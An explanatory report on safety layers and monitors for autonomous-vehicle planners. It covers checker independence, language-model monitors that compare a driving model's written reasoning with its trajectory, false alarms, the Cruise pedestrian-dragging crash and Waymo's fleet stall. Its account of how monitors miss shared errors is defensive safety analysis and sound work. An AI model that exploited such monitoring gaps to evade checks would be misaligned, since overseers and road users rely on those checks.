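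When Wang switched the layer off, the planner trained with it collided almost ten times as often as one that had never had a layer. It had learned to rely on the layer because its dangerous requests had no consequences during training. Krasowski and colleagues' lane-changing planner showed the same weakness. Their layer uses reachable sets to block unsafe choices before the planner picks one, and engages a verified cruise control if no choice is safe. In Wang's comparison, that planner's collision rate was zero with its layer and 23% without it. The penalty for corrections largely fixes the problem, though the planner makes slightly less progress. Developers who train a planner with a layer have good reason to test it without the layer too, because the layer's assumptions will sometimes fail, leaving only the planner to prevent collisions.

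These planners receive the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and the layer checks their plans against the same data. End-to-end planners work from camera images and may not produce a list of the objects around the car. The methods can still apply to them, since Pek and colleagues' layer needs only the planned trajectory and the detected obstacles. But engineers then have to run a separate detector for the layer, and the proof covers only what that detector finds. If the planner swerves around a cyclist whom the detector has missed, the layer may reject the swerve and replace it with a trajectory it has proved safe for an empty lane.

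## How safety layers miss dangers, brake without cause and stop in harmful places

A safety layer can let a dangerous trajectory through, reject a harmless one, or correctly reject a dangerous one but replace it with something just as bad. The proofs in the previous section assume correct perception, so they don't rule out any of these failures on a real street.

### Errors that the planner and the checker share

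As an invented example, suppose that once every 10,000 miles a planner proposes a trajectory that would cause a collision, and the checker misses 1% of those trajectories. If the two fail independently, the result is one collision every million miles.

Now suppose that 10% of the dangerous proposals come from a perception error that also affects the checker, such as a pedestrian missing from the list of road users that both components use. The checker passes all of these proposals, plus 1% of the rest. If $s$ is the share of dangerous proposals with a shared cause and $m$ is the checker's miss rate for the others, the fraction that gets through is

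$$s + (1-s)\,m = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$$

That comes to one collision every 92,000 miles or so, about eleven times as many as before. The table gives the miles per collision for other values.

| Share with a common cause | Checker misses 1% of the rest | Checker misses 0.1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 1% | 503,000 | 910,000 |
| 10% | 92,000 | 99,000 |

If failures are independent, a checker that misses a tenth as many dangers makes the car ten times safer. If a tenth of the dangers have a shared cause, the same improvement makes the car only 8% safer, and even a perfect checker could not get it past 100,000 miles between failures. So $s$, the share of dangers with a shared cause, usually matters more than $m$, the checker's miss rate on the rest, and is much harder to measure. Testing the checker on scenes with a correct list of objects, as SafetyNet's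 simulation did, measures $m$ but not $s$.

Even components that work in different ways, such as Mosaic's two planners, can fail together far more often than independence would predict.

### A second detector, and what it may borrow

One remedy is to give the checker its own way of finding obstacles. Perception Simplex does this by extending the Simplex principle, in which a simple verified component takes over from a complex one, to perception. Its safety layer groups lidar points into objects with a classical geometric algorithm and no neural network. For an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$, the algorithm guarantees detection if

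$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. If $k$ were 0.01 and $b$ were 0.2 metres, the guarantee would cover an obstacle half a metre tall only within 30 metres. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² can stop in 30 metres from about 15 m/s, ignoring delays, so the detection limit also sets a speed limit. When the layer finds an obstacle in the way that the learned system has missed, it brings the car to a full stop.

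The geometric detector can't tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it also stops the car for things that are merely nearby. The learned system estimates the lane boundaries, which would help the safety layer. But safety standards for road vehicles and aircraft software prohibit a safety layer from relying on unverifiable outputs of this kind, according to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026). (This is Ayoosh Bansal of the University of Illinois, not the Bansal of ChauffeurNet, and the colleagues include Lui Sha, who devised Simplex.) *Synergistic Simplex* uses a graph of the dependencies between components to determine when the safety layer can use such outputs without harm.

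The safety detector loses its guarantee if it takes input from any processing stage that also feeds the learned obstacle detector. Suppose an early stage deletes the lidar points that belong to a pedestrian, so the learned detector misses her. A safety detector that works from the raw points can still find her. If it takes its points from the same stage, the error may reach it too, which is the shared cause in the arithmetic above. With a 50% chance that the error reaches it and an 80% chance that the learned detector's miss affects the car's driving, the danger gets through 40% of the time instead of never.

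Lane detection doesn't feed the obstacle detector, so Bansal and colleagues allow the safety layer to use it. If only the obstacle detector fails, the lane boundaries are still right and the layer still catches the danger. If both fail, borrowing does increase the risk. Let $a$ be the probability that a lane error leads directly to unsafe driving, $o$ the same for a missed obstacle, and $l$ the probability that a lane error disables the safety detector. When both faults are present, the probability of unsafe driving is

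- $a + o - ao$ with no safety layer,
- $a$ with a safety layer that borrows nothing,
- $a + ol - aol$ with a safety layer that borrows the lanes.

With $a = 0.5$, $o = 0.8$ and $l = 0.5$, these come to 90%, 50% and 70%. Bansal and colleagues exclude the double failure from the guarantee because, they argue, a car with the wrong lane boundaries is in danger anyway.

That is reasonable if double failures are rare. However, their test system takes both outputs from one end-to-end network, TransFuser++, which uses a single set of camera and lidar data. The graph requires only that neither output feeds the other, and the system meets that condition, but heavy rain or low sun could plausibly degrade both at once. The proof doesn't cover how often that would happen.

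The researchers tested Perception Simplex in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. To create a missed detection, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with a stationary obstacle in the lane, so the car drove as if the obstacle weren't there. Without a safety layer, the car hit the obstacle in all ten runs. It had no collisions in ten runs with Perception Simplex, and none with the version that borrows lane boundaries.

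Each of these runs ended when the car stopped for the obstacle, so none completed the route. In a separate test in nuPlan, the safety layer sent the obstacle's position to the planner and let it replan before braking. The car then completed 29 of 39 runs, usually because the planner had started a lane change early enough.

Because the researchers planted the fault, the experiment shows how the layer responds to a missed obstacle, not how often it would face one. The conditions were also easy, with no traffic, clear daylight and working sensors. The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away from the car, which leave it more room. Bansal and colleagues describe crossing traffic, which a city car needs protection from, as an open problem. A lidar failure would also disable both the learned detector and the safety detector.

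### Dangers that distances and speeds do not reveal

A trajectory can be wrong even if it keeps well clear of everything. For example, a car that goes straight from a left-turn lane may have an empty road ahead, and one that passes a stopped school bus may have plenty of room on every side. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that RSS, control barrier functions and Simplex controllers work with distances and speeds, and are not designed to detect a misread direction or a nonexistent object that the model has reported.

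These errors matter more with vision-language-action models, which drive using camera images and text, such as a route instruction. Li and colleagues built a monitor for one such model, LMDrive, that compares the instruction with the planned path. If the instruction is to turn left, the last planned point must lie more than 20 degrees left of straight ahead. Otherwise, a rule-based driver takes over for at least a second. The test applies only on the approach to a junction, because once the car is turning, a correct path is nearly straight relative to its heading. A second test checks whether the car is applying the throttle without moving.

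Neither test triggered on 16 simulated routes, each driven five times per configuration. This is little evidence of whether the tests work, since the model may not have made these mistakes or the thresholds may have missed them. The monitor still affected the driving because it also limited steering and throttle during normal operation. Clearer text instructions had raised the model's score to 40.5 out of 100, but it fell to 35.7 when Li and colleagues added the monitor. They attribute the drop to those limits, which cut evasive manoeuvres short. The 95% intervals overlap slightly, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

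Some newer driving models write out a reason before they output a trajectory, so a checker can also compare the two. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) studied Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA. The model might write that it will change lanes to the left because the traffic ahead is slow and there is a gap, then output a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. The researchers collected 150 pairs of written reasons and trajectories in simulation. They first judged by hand whether the reason was true to the scene, safe and coherent, and then whether the trajectory did what the text described.

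A third of the written reasons, 50 in all, failed the first test. In 43 of them, the text described the scene wrongly or without enough visual support, for instance by placing a vehicle ahead when it was in the next lane. The text was acceptable in 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes and 3 of 8 cases of yielding. The text was therefore least reliable where a driver has to judge gaps and other people's movements. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so these rates won't match those of ordinary driving.

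Among the 100 pairs with acceptable reasons, 26 trajectories did not match the text. Seven of those 26 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a warning sign, although most of the mismatched trajectories were safe.

An automatic monitor can misjudge whether a sentence matches a list of coordinates if it lacks information about the lane. In one example, the text called for a nudge to the left around a rubbish bin, and the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading. The two matched, because the road curved to the right and the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Yu and colleagues therefore gave the monitor the car's position relative to the lane. With Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model, as the judge, the monitor found 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matching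 pairs. Without the lane information, it found 18 mismatches and wrongly flagged 15 matching pairs.

When the monitors were used to detect danger instead of mismatches, the best one flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories and 18 of the 91 safe ones. Monitors can also be too slow. The driving model produces a new plan every tenth of a second, but one of the language models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, typically needed 3.75 seconds to judge a plan. A faster decision model, which returns only a score, took about a tenth of a second but flagged 38 of the 91 safe trajectories.

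This method too can miss a danger when the same error affects both the text and the trajectory. If the model fails to detect a cyclist, neither will take the cyclist into account, and the two will match. Two of the nine unsafe trajectories in the test matched their text, as did 5 of 15 in a separate set of hazardous scenes. The test also excluded the 50 pairs with bad reasons, which contained 8 of the 17 unsafe trajectories in the whole collection. People identified the bad reasons in this study, but a working system would need another component to do so. Written reasoning also doesn't always influence the driving. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Alpamayo 1.5's text influenced its actions but that of another model, ORION, did not.

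### Why rare false alarms still outnumber real dangers

Many planners make a new plan ten times a second. At 30 mph a car takes two minutes to drive a mile, so the checker, which tests every plan, makes 1,200 checks a mile and 12 million in 10,000 miles. If it wrongly rejects one harmless trajectory in a million, it intervenes needlessly 12 times over that distance. The planner in the earlier example proposes one trajectory that would cause a collision in the same 10,000 miles, so about 12 of the checker's 13 interventions are needless.

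This count treats each false rejection as a separate event. But a reflection that looks like an obstacle may cause twenty rejections in a row, in which case the same error rate produces fewer, longer interventions.

Whether the layer is still worth having depends on how much harm its needless interventions cause. If it responds by braking hard, the driver behind will sometimes hit the car. Per 10,000 miles, the layer prevents 0.99 collisions and brakes needlessly 12 times, so it reduces the number of collisions as long as fewer than about 8% of those needless stops cause one. If developers improve the planner until it proposes a collision only once every 100,000 miles, the layer still brakes needlessly 12 times per 10,000 miles, or 120 times for each real danger, and the break-even point drops to about 0.8%. The layer could therefore make a good planner more dangerous even if it makes a poor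 one safer. Collisions also differ in severity, and a low-speed bump from behind is worth accepting to avoid hitting a pedestrian, so a full comparison would have to weigh injuries as well as count crashes.

Bansal and colleagues produced needless stops in their second experiment by placing the undetected obstacle in the next lane, where it was no threat. The car completed all ten runs without a safety layer but only one with Perception Simplex, which kept braking because it couldn't determine which lane the obstacle was in. When the layer used the borrowed lane boundaries, it braked fully only for obstacles in the car's own lane and released the throttle for those in the next one. The car then completed seven of the ten runs, taking about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds without the layer.

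A crude check can do much worse than delay the car. In one configuration, Li and colleagues added a monitor based on time to collision to a retrained version of LMDrive. Its driving score, which combines progress with penalties for infractions, fell from 32.5 to 22.0. The car completed 34% of the average route instead of 45%, and its penalties for infractions also increased, so the lost progress brought no gain in safety. The model was weak even without the monitor, and a better planner might have coped differently with the interruptions.

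Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring two flags in a row before the monitor raises an alarm. When Yu and colleagues tried this with a small language model as the judge, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of mismatches the monitor found fell from 88% to 60%. While the monitor waits for the next plan, a car moving at 15 m/s travels another 1.5 metres. That may not matter in a queue of traffic, but it can determine whether the car stops before hitting a child.

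A safety layer can also match its response to the reliability of the alarm. At the strictest setting, about 77% to 88% of the alarms from Yu and colleagues' lane-aware monitor were correct, but it caught no more than 42% of the mismatches. They consider this setting suitable for triggering a fallback manoeuvre. At the loosest setting, the monitors caught at least 88% of the mismatches, but most alarms were false, which is acceptable only if the response is minor, such as saving the plan for engineers to review. Similarly, releasing the throttle for an obstacle in the next lane does little harm if the alarm is false and gives the car a head start on braking if it is real.

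### A pullover with a pedestrian under the car

The fallback can be dangerous even when an alarm is justified. When a car can't continue its trip, it should reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that, despite the name, nothing ensures that the risk is the lowest available. Its main example is the crash of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco involving a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors.

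Koopman reconstructed the crash from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began to cross on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and entered the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below are in seconds from the Cruise car's impact with her.

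| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crossing. The Cruise car is doing 5.5 mph and accelerating. |
| −5.3 | She leaves its lane. It has reached 13.5 mph. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car's software stops tracking her, apart from brief intervals. |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead. It is doing 18.4 mph. |
| −0.41 | Its collision checker predicts an impact. |
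| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the collision as a side impact. |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over. |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car begins to slow down. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good. |

The first failure was a missed danger. The car accelerated while the pedestrian was in its lane because a learned prediction module predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Nearly five seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them, but it didn't check for collisions between other road users. Exponent found that braking when she entered the car's lane would have avoided any contact, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. By the time the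 collision checker predicted an impact, the car was about 3.4 metres away, and stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of about 10 m/s², roughly the limit of the tyres.

Quinn Emanuel's report emphasises that none of this would have happened if the Nissan's driver, who fled, had not hit the pedestrian first. Some Cruise staff called it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact. Koopman replies that driverless cars will inevitably encounter accidents that other people cause and must respond sensibly to nearly all of them. Exponent concluded that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved in this type of situation.

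The pullover is harder to excuse. Moving out of traffic after a minor side impact makes sense, because another vehicle could hit a car that stays in its lane, but moving is safe only if the software has classified the collision correctly. Here the software relied on tracking data from just before the impact, when the car's body largely hid the pedestrian from the lidar. It therefore treated the collision as a side impact and started the pullover a twentieth of a second after the car had stopped. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move.

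The car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because a wheel began to spin against her body, which the software registered as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise, it might have continued for as much as 30 metres. The left camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, too late to prevent the pullover because the car was already moving.

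According to Koopman, Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so every component worked roughly as its designers intended. They had given the car a fallback for a collision, but no way to check whether somebody was underneath. Koopman argues that after losing track of a pedestrian it had probably hit, the car should at least have needed approval from remote staff before it moved. That would sometimes leave a car standing in traffic for a minute after a trivial bump. The delay seems minor compared with what happened here, though it becomes harder to accept if many cars need approval at once.

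Cruise's handling of the crash added to the damage. The law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current and former staff and contractors. It found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Cruise's representatives played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging, because they expected the video to show it. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. The state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. The law firm did not interview regulators or assess the safety of the cars, so its report is better evidence about what people at Cruise knew than about how to design a fallback.

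### When a whole fleet stops

The car should have stayed where it was in the Cruise crash, but staying put was the problem when San Francisco had a power cut on 20 December 2025. The cut affected about a third of the city, including 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets with their hazard lights flashing, some in the middle of a ride. Mission Local (2025) reported that Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

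The cars treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and that so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, which the cars need to reach remote staff. Waymo's account doesn't mention this, and it is unclear how many cars were waiting for an answer and how many had lost contact.

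An invented example shows how suddenly such a system can become overloaded. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and ten remote assistants, who each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 1,200 requests an hour. If each car normally asks for help once every five hours, the assistants receive 160 requests an hour and are mostly idle. During a power cut, each moving car meets a dark signal every five minutes and asks for confirmation at one in five, or 2.4 times an hour. With all 800 cars moving, that would be 1,920 requests an hour, more than the assistants can handle. Cars join the queue until only 500 are still moving, because 500 cars generate 1,200 requests an hour. The other 300 are stopped in the road, where each waits an average of 15 minutes.

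If the cars asked half as often, they would make 960 requests an hour and the queue would nearly disappear. Waymo later set out to do roughly this, and began sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It explained that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment, and that they had worked well in smaller outages. The calculation suggests that they worked because staff had enough spare capacity to handle the extra requests in a small outage, so Waymo would not have learned from those outages how the same rule would work in one that covered a third of the city.

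The problem again comes from shared causes, because all the cars in a fleet run the same software and a power cut gives hundreds of them the same reason to stop within minutes. A small staff could serve a large fleet if the cars needed help for unrelated reasons, but might not be enough when hundreds need it at once. Testing a single car would not reveal this problem, because a brief, cautious pause at a dark signal would count as safe behaviour.

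A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stranded taxis were also blocking other taxis, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote assistance system handles each car separately.

The danger is greatest for people who are nowhere near the cars. A fire engine held up behind a stalled taxi may reach a fire too late, and Axios raises the possibility that hundreds of cars could stall after an earthquake or during a flood or wildfire. Waymo paused its service partly to keep the streets clear for emergency crews, instructing its cars to pull over and then returning them to their depots in waves. This works only for cars that can still receive the instruction and have somewhere to go. A car that loses its connection in gridlock must find a harmless place to stop without help, which requires more complex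 decisions than the emergency stop most of the safety layers described so far use as a last resort.

Waymo's change also carries a risk, because each confirmation request gave a person the chance to catch a mistake at a junction with no working lights. Waymo doesn't say how often its staff told a car to wait, so it's unclear how much protection the cars lose by sending fewer requests.

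## What operators disclose about their safety layers

Companies publish even less about the safety layers in their cars than about the staff who help from outside the car. Of the nine developers compared here, all with commercial products or trials, six describe some kind of check on the planner's choice. None appears to publish how often that check overrides the planner, or how the same planner drives without it. Outsiders can therefore compare the designs but can't tell how much safety each layer adds.

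### How independent is Waymo's checker?

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories generated by the driving network in the car. That network is a smaller one trained to reproduce the behaviour of a large driving model. In the large model, one network combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. Both feed the World Decoder, which predicts other road users' movements, draws a map, generates trajectories for the car and outputs "signals for trajectory validation".

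Waymo gave some more detail about its safety layer in August 2026 in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, which calls the layer independent and "AI-based". The layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning to check every proposed trajectory against hard limits from physics and traffic law. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo doesn't list the limits, describe the manoeuvre that replaces a rejected trajectory or say what data the layer uses.

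That last omission matters most because a layer can have its own code, computer and training and still depend on the planner's perception of the street. The World Decoder produces both the trajectories and the validation signals from the same inputs, so if those inputs omit a pedestrian, both may fail to account for her. A checker that used only these signals would violate the condition in *Synergistic Simplex* that a safety detector share no processing stage with the learned obstacle detector. Waymo doesn't say that its layer uses only these signals, and the layer may well process some sensor data itself.

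Some of the checks would still work despite a shared perception error. For example, taking a bend with a radius of 20 metres at 15 m/s requires a sideways acceleration of about 11 m/s², which is more than tyres can normally provide. The layer can calculate that acceleration from the trajectory alone. The error would most affect the collision check, which protects pedestrians, because that check needs the position of everybody nearby.

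Waymo's checker is learned, so it could recognise dangers that rules about distance and speed miss, such as a police officer's signal to stop. But Simplex gets its guarantee from a checker simple enough for engineers to verify. The evidence for a neural network has to come mainly from tests, and Waymo publishes no miss rate or false-alarm rate for its checker.

Shared training could also give the planner and the checker similar blind spots. Waymo uses another learned system, the Critic, to find bad driving in logs and simulations, and says that without it the planner would risk "grading its own homework". But both derive from the same foundation model, and Waymo doesn't say whether the onboard safety layer also derives from it.

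### Zoox's second perception system

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, makes a stronger claim of independence. CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), a reprint of Zoox's text, describes a collision check that uses "its own perception and algorithms" to decide whether the main system's trajectory is safe or requires intervention.

A 2024 Zoox job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, describes a collision avoidance system that runs in parallel with the main software. It applies geometric algorithms and deep learning to raw sensor data to detect near-collisions along the car's intended path. Working from raw data avoids the shared processing stage that may weaken Waymo's checker. However, the system still relies on the car's sensors, so heavy rain could affect both it and the main software, and its deep learning component may have the same gaps in its training data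 as the main software.

Zoox also holds a patent for a system of this kind, *Collision avoidance system with trajectory validation* (King, Packer and colleagues, 2021). According to its abstract, the main system can supply a second trajectory, such as one that slows the car, along with its preferred one. The secondary system checks whether a trajectory leads to a collision, is consistent with the car's current or previous position and is within the car's abilities. The patent doesn't show whether Zoox's robotaxis work this way. If they do, the check is independent, but the substitute trajectory still comes from the system being checked.

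Zoox estimates the rate of collisions, injuries and deaths for the whole vehicle, including the checker. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that this method is the company's own and not an independent certification. Zoox withholds its fleet's current figure (The Next Web, 2026). It also gives no figure for the checker's interventions.

### NVIDIA's two stacks in a car with a driver

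In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end model does most of the driving, and a classical safety stack runs beside it. NVIDIA, which supplies both, describes the product as enhanced Level 2 driver assistance. A human is still the driver, so we can't tell from the CLA whether the two stacks would be safe without one. The new S-Class has a similar parallel design. NVIDIA calls it "L4-ready", which describes the architecture but doesn't mean that the car drives itself.

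A product brief from NVIDIA (2025) shows most clearly how the stacks fit together. Its diagram has an end-to-end model, a modular stack with perception, prediction and planning, a box for "Anomalies and Uncertainty", and another for safety guardrails. The controller receives either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan". This design looks much like SafetyNet, except that the substitute plans come from a second complete planner. In June 2026, NVIDIA added that the guardrails are deterministic, rule-based functions that include its automatic emergency braking.

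RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) gives a different account of the choice, in which the car picks the safer and more comfortable of two paths. It reports that Sarah Tariq, an NVIDIA vice president, said this was usually the AI's path. A scoring rule like this may substitute a better trajectory for a barely acceptable one that a checker with a veto would leave alone. RoboHorizon is a weak source for an engineering detail, but "usually" is the closest any of the nine companies comes to disclosing an override rate.

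NVIDIA publishes some targets. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, gives an example requirement for driver assistance that allows one needless emergency braking event at high speed every 10,000 hours. A system that tested for danger ten times a second would make 360 million tests in that time. At the false-alarm rate of one in a million used in the previous section, it would brake needlessly 360 times, so the target is demanding. Topan and colleagues present it as an illustration and don't report whether any car meets it.

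The CLA was Euro NCAP's best performer of 2025. That award covers protection in a crash as well as features such as emergency braking, so it is weak evidence of how well the classical stack corrects the end-to-end model. NVIDIA claims only that its software contributed to the rating.

### Aurora and Torc: rules inside and around a learned planner

Aurora, a self-driving truck company, builds its rules into the choice between trajectories. *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024) describes the method. The software proposes a broad set of behaviours that the truck can physically perform. A learned model ranks them using the same maximum-entropy formula as DriveIRL, and the truck starts to follow the highest-ranked one. This process repeats many times a second.

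The ranking step also enforces what Aurora calls invariants, which are requirements that must hold throughout the drive. The truck must stop at red lights, stay on the roadway and not avoid one collision by causing another. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, cites Texas traffic law as a source of these rules. Any behaviour the law doesn't specify, such as how sharply to slow down when another driver cuts in, is based on recordings of expert drivers and on staff labels of which of two behaviours is better in virtual tests.

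Bagnell uses "invariant" in the computer-science sense of a property that each step preserves. The Simplex proof relies on the same kind of property, but Bagnell doesn't give such a proof for Aurora's software. He acknowledges that a rule against leaving the roadway is useful only if the software has a meaningful representation of the roadway. If the software misplaces the edge, the rule will hold the truck to the wrong edge.

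Invariants can also conflict. If a car is coming the wrong way down the truck's lane and the only free space is the grass verge, every proposal breaks a rule, and the outcome depends on which rule takes priority. Aurora doesn't specify this in its account, although Bagnell mentions wrong-way traffic as a case where recordings are too scarce and written rules help.

Torc, Daimler Truck's self-driving subsidiary, trains perception, prediction and planning modules together and supports them with "deterministic, rule-based guardrails". The modules stay separate so that engineers can inspect what each one passes on. Torc doesn't say what the guardrails forbid or what the truck does when a plan breaks one. A truck needs more room to stop than a car, so a guardrail has to act earlier, and stopping in a motorway lane is a poor fallback. Neither Aurora nor Torc reports measurements of how its rules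 perform.

### Mobileye's three systems

Mobileye uses a design called Primary-Guardian-Fallback for driving decisions that a majority vote among three systems can't always settle. A vote on whether to brake can tolerate one wrong answer, but there is no majority when one system proposes going left, another right and another straight on. In Mobileye's design, the Primary and the Fallback each produce a trajectory, and the Guardian only checks whether the Primary's is valid. If it is, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car follows the Fallback's.

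Mobileye's slides state that this keeps the main benefit of a majority vote. If each system fails with probability at most $\epsilon$, and the failures are independent, the chance of a wrong result shrinks with $\epsilon^2$. The reason is that any single failure is harmless. If the Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects it and the Fallback takes over, and if the Guardian wrongly rejects a good trajectory, the Fallback still supplies another. The result is wrong only if at least two systems fail, so when each fails with probability $\epsilon$, the total is

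$$3\epsilon^2(1-\epsilon) + \epsilon^3$$

With $\epsilon$ at one in a thousand, this comes to about three in a million. But if a tenth of each system's failures have a cause common to all three, the result is wrong about once in 9,800 cases, only about ten times better than one system alone. Using different sensors for the three roles, such as a camera, radar and lidar, should reduce the common causes. Mobileye doesn't publish how often its systems fail together, which is needed to apply the theorem, but it has published the formulas for its distance rules, RSS, so outsiders can examine that part of the design.

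### Wayve, Tesla and Baidu

Wayve, Tesla and Baidu don't seem to have publicly described a trajectory checker of their own, though their cars may have one.

Wayve, a British company, develops end-to-end driving software for carmakers and for robotaxi trials with Uber. Its February 2026 funding announcement, carried by the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, mentions a "safety-by-design architecture" but doesn't explain it.

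Tesla's system is an end-to-end network that uses only cameras, according to a profile of Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, published with *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). According to the profile, Elluswamy said in early 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin ran without a safety driver. How Tesla handles a bad trajectory from the network therefore matters as much as how Waymo handles one.

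Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, advertises how many safety layers its cars have but does not describe them. Gasgoo's *Baidu Apollo launches Apollo ADFM large model, sixth-gen unmanned Robotaxi* (2024) reports ten layers of safety redundancy and six "MRC" strategies. A Baidu slide deck expands MRC as minimal risk conditions, while ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* expands it as "Multi-level Redundancy Control". These are different features, since a car can have a way to reach a safe stop or a redundant planner without having the other.

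### The dispute over pure end-to-end driving

In a pure end-to-end system, one network turns sensor data into driving commands with no hand-written stage in between. Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) summarises an October 2025 post in which Elluswamy argued for this approach. He argued that human values are very hard to write down and easier to learn from data. Teslarati quotes him as saying that self-driving cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems", small choices between competing harms.

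For example, a driver stuck behind a cyclist on a narrow road has to weigh the delay, the cyclist's comfort and the risk from oncoming traffic, and no traffic law specifies how much weight to give each. Recordings of human drivers contain thousands of such decisions.

Elluswamy also objects to the interfaces between modules, in a passage that the blogger qwagrox reproduces in *Introduction*. The list of objects that a perception module passes on may not record that a pedestrian is looking at her phone or that an animal is about to cross. Engineers can add such details only if they think of them in advance. End-to-end training uses errors in the final trajectory to adjust every earlier part of the network, so the network can learn to keep whatever information helps it drive.

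This argument also counts against some safety layers. A checker that relies on a list of objects may have less information than the planner it overrules, and could reject a swerve around something missing from the list.

Waymo's main objection to pure end-to-end systems is that engineers can't easily find out why they made a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*) that these systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. Waymo has more driverless experience than its rivals, so its judgement deserves some weight, but it published no results from its trials of these systems. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo wants others to meet favour a company with Waymo's head start.

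Urmson objects that human drivers often roll through stop signs, so a network that copies them will too. Engineers then add code to force a full stop, and more code for the next bad habit, until they have too many patches to maintain. He compares this to whack-a-mole and predicts that systems sold as end-to-end won't be end-to-end in practice. Developers can instead filter rolling stops out of the training data, but this approach only works for bad habits they already know about. Mobileye adds that a network may reproduce a common mistake rather than a rare correct action.

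The companies' systems are more alike than the argument suggests. Waymo's foundation model also lets error signals flow through the whole network during training, and Torc trains its modules end to end. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* makes the same point about Waymo and Tesla. NVIDIA combines an end-to-end model with rules, and GM's *Compound AI* describes the whole industry as moving towards learned systems with some structure added back. The remaining dispute is over whether the car should keep intermediate results that people and checkers can read, and whether other software should be able to overrule the network.

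The imitation failures described earlier are evidence for a veto, at least for clear limits such as red lights and tyre grip. Elluswamy's argument is hard to dismiss for finer judgements, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, because a strict rule could easily make the driving worse.

### The missing measurements

| Company | Described response to a rejected plan | Published evidence on overrides |
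|---|---|---|
| Waymo | "Hard backstop", manoeuvre not given | None found |
| Zoox | Intervention, manoeuvre not given | None found |
| NVIDIA | Fallback plan | The AI's path "usually" wins, at second hand |
| Aurora | Another proposal ranks higher | None found |
| Torc | Not given | None found |
| Mobileye | The Fallback's trajectory | A theorem, no measurements |
| Wayve, Tesla, Baidu | No trajectory check described | None found |

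None of these companies publishes an override rate for its current system. Such a rate would be easy to misread on its own, as is SafetyNet's figure of 7.9% of driving time.

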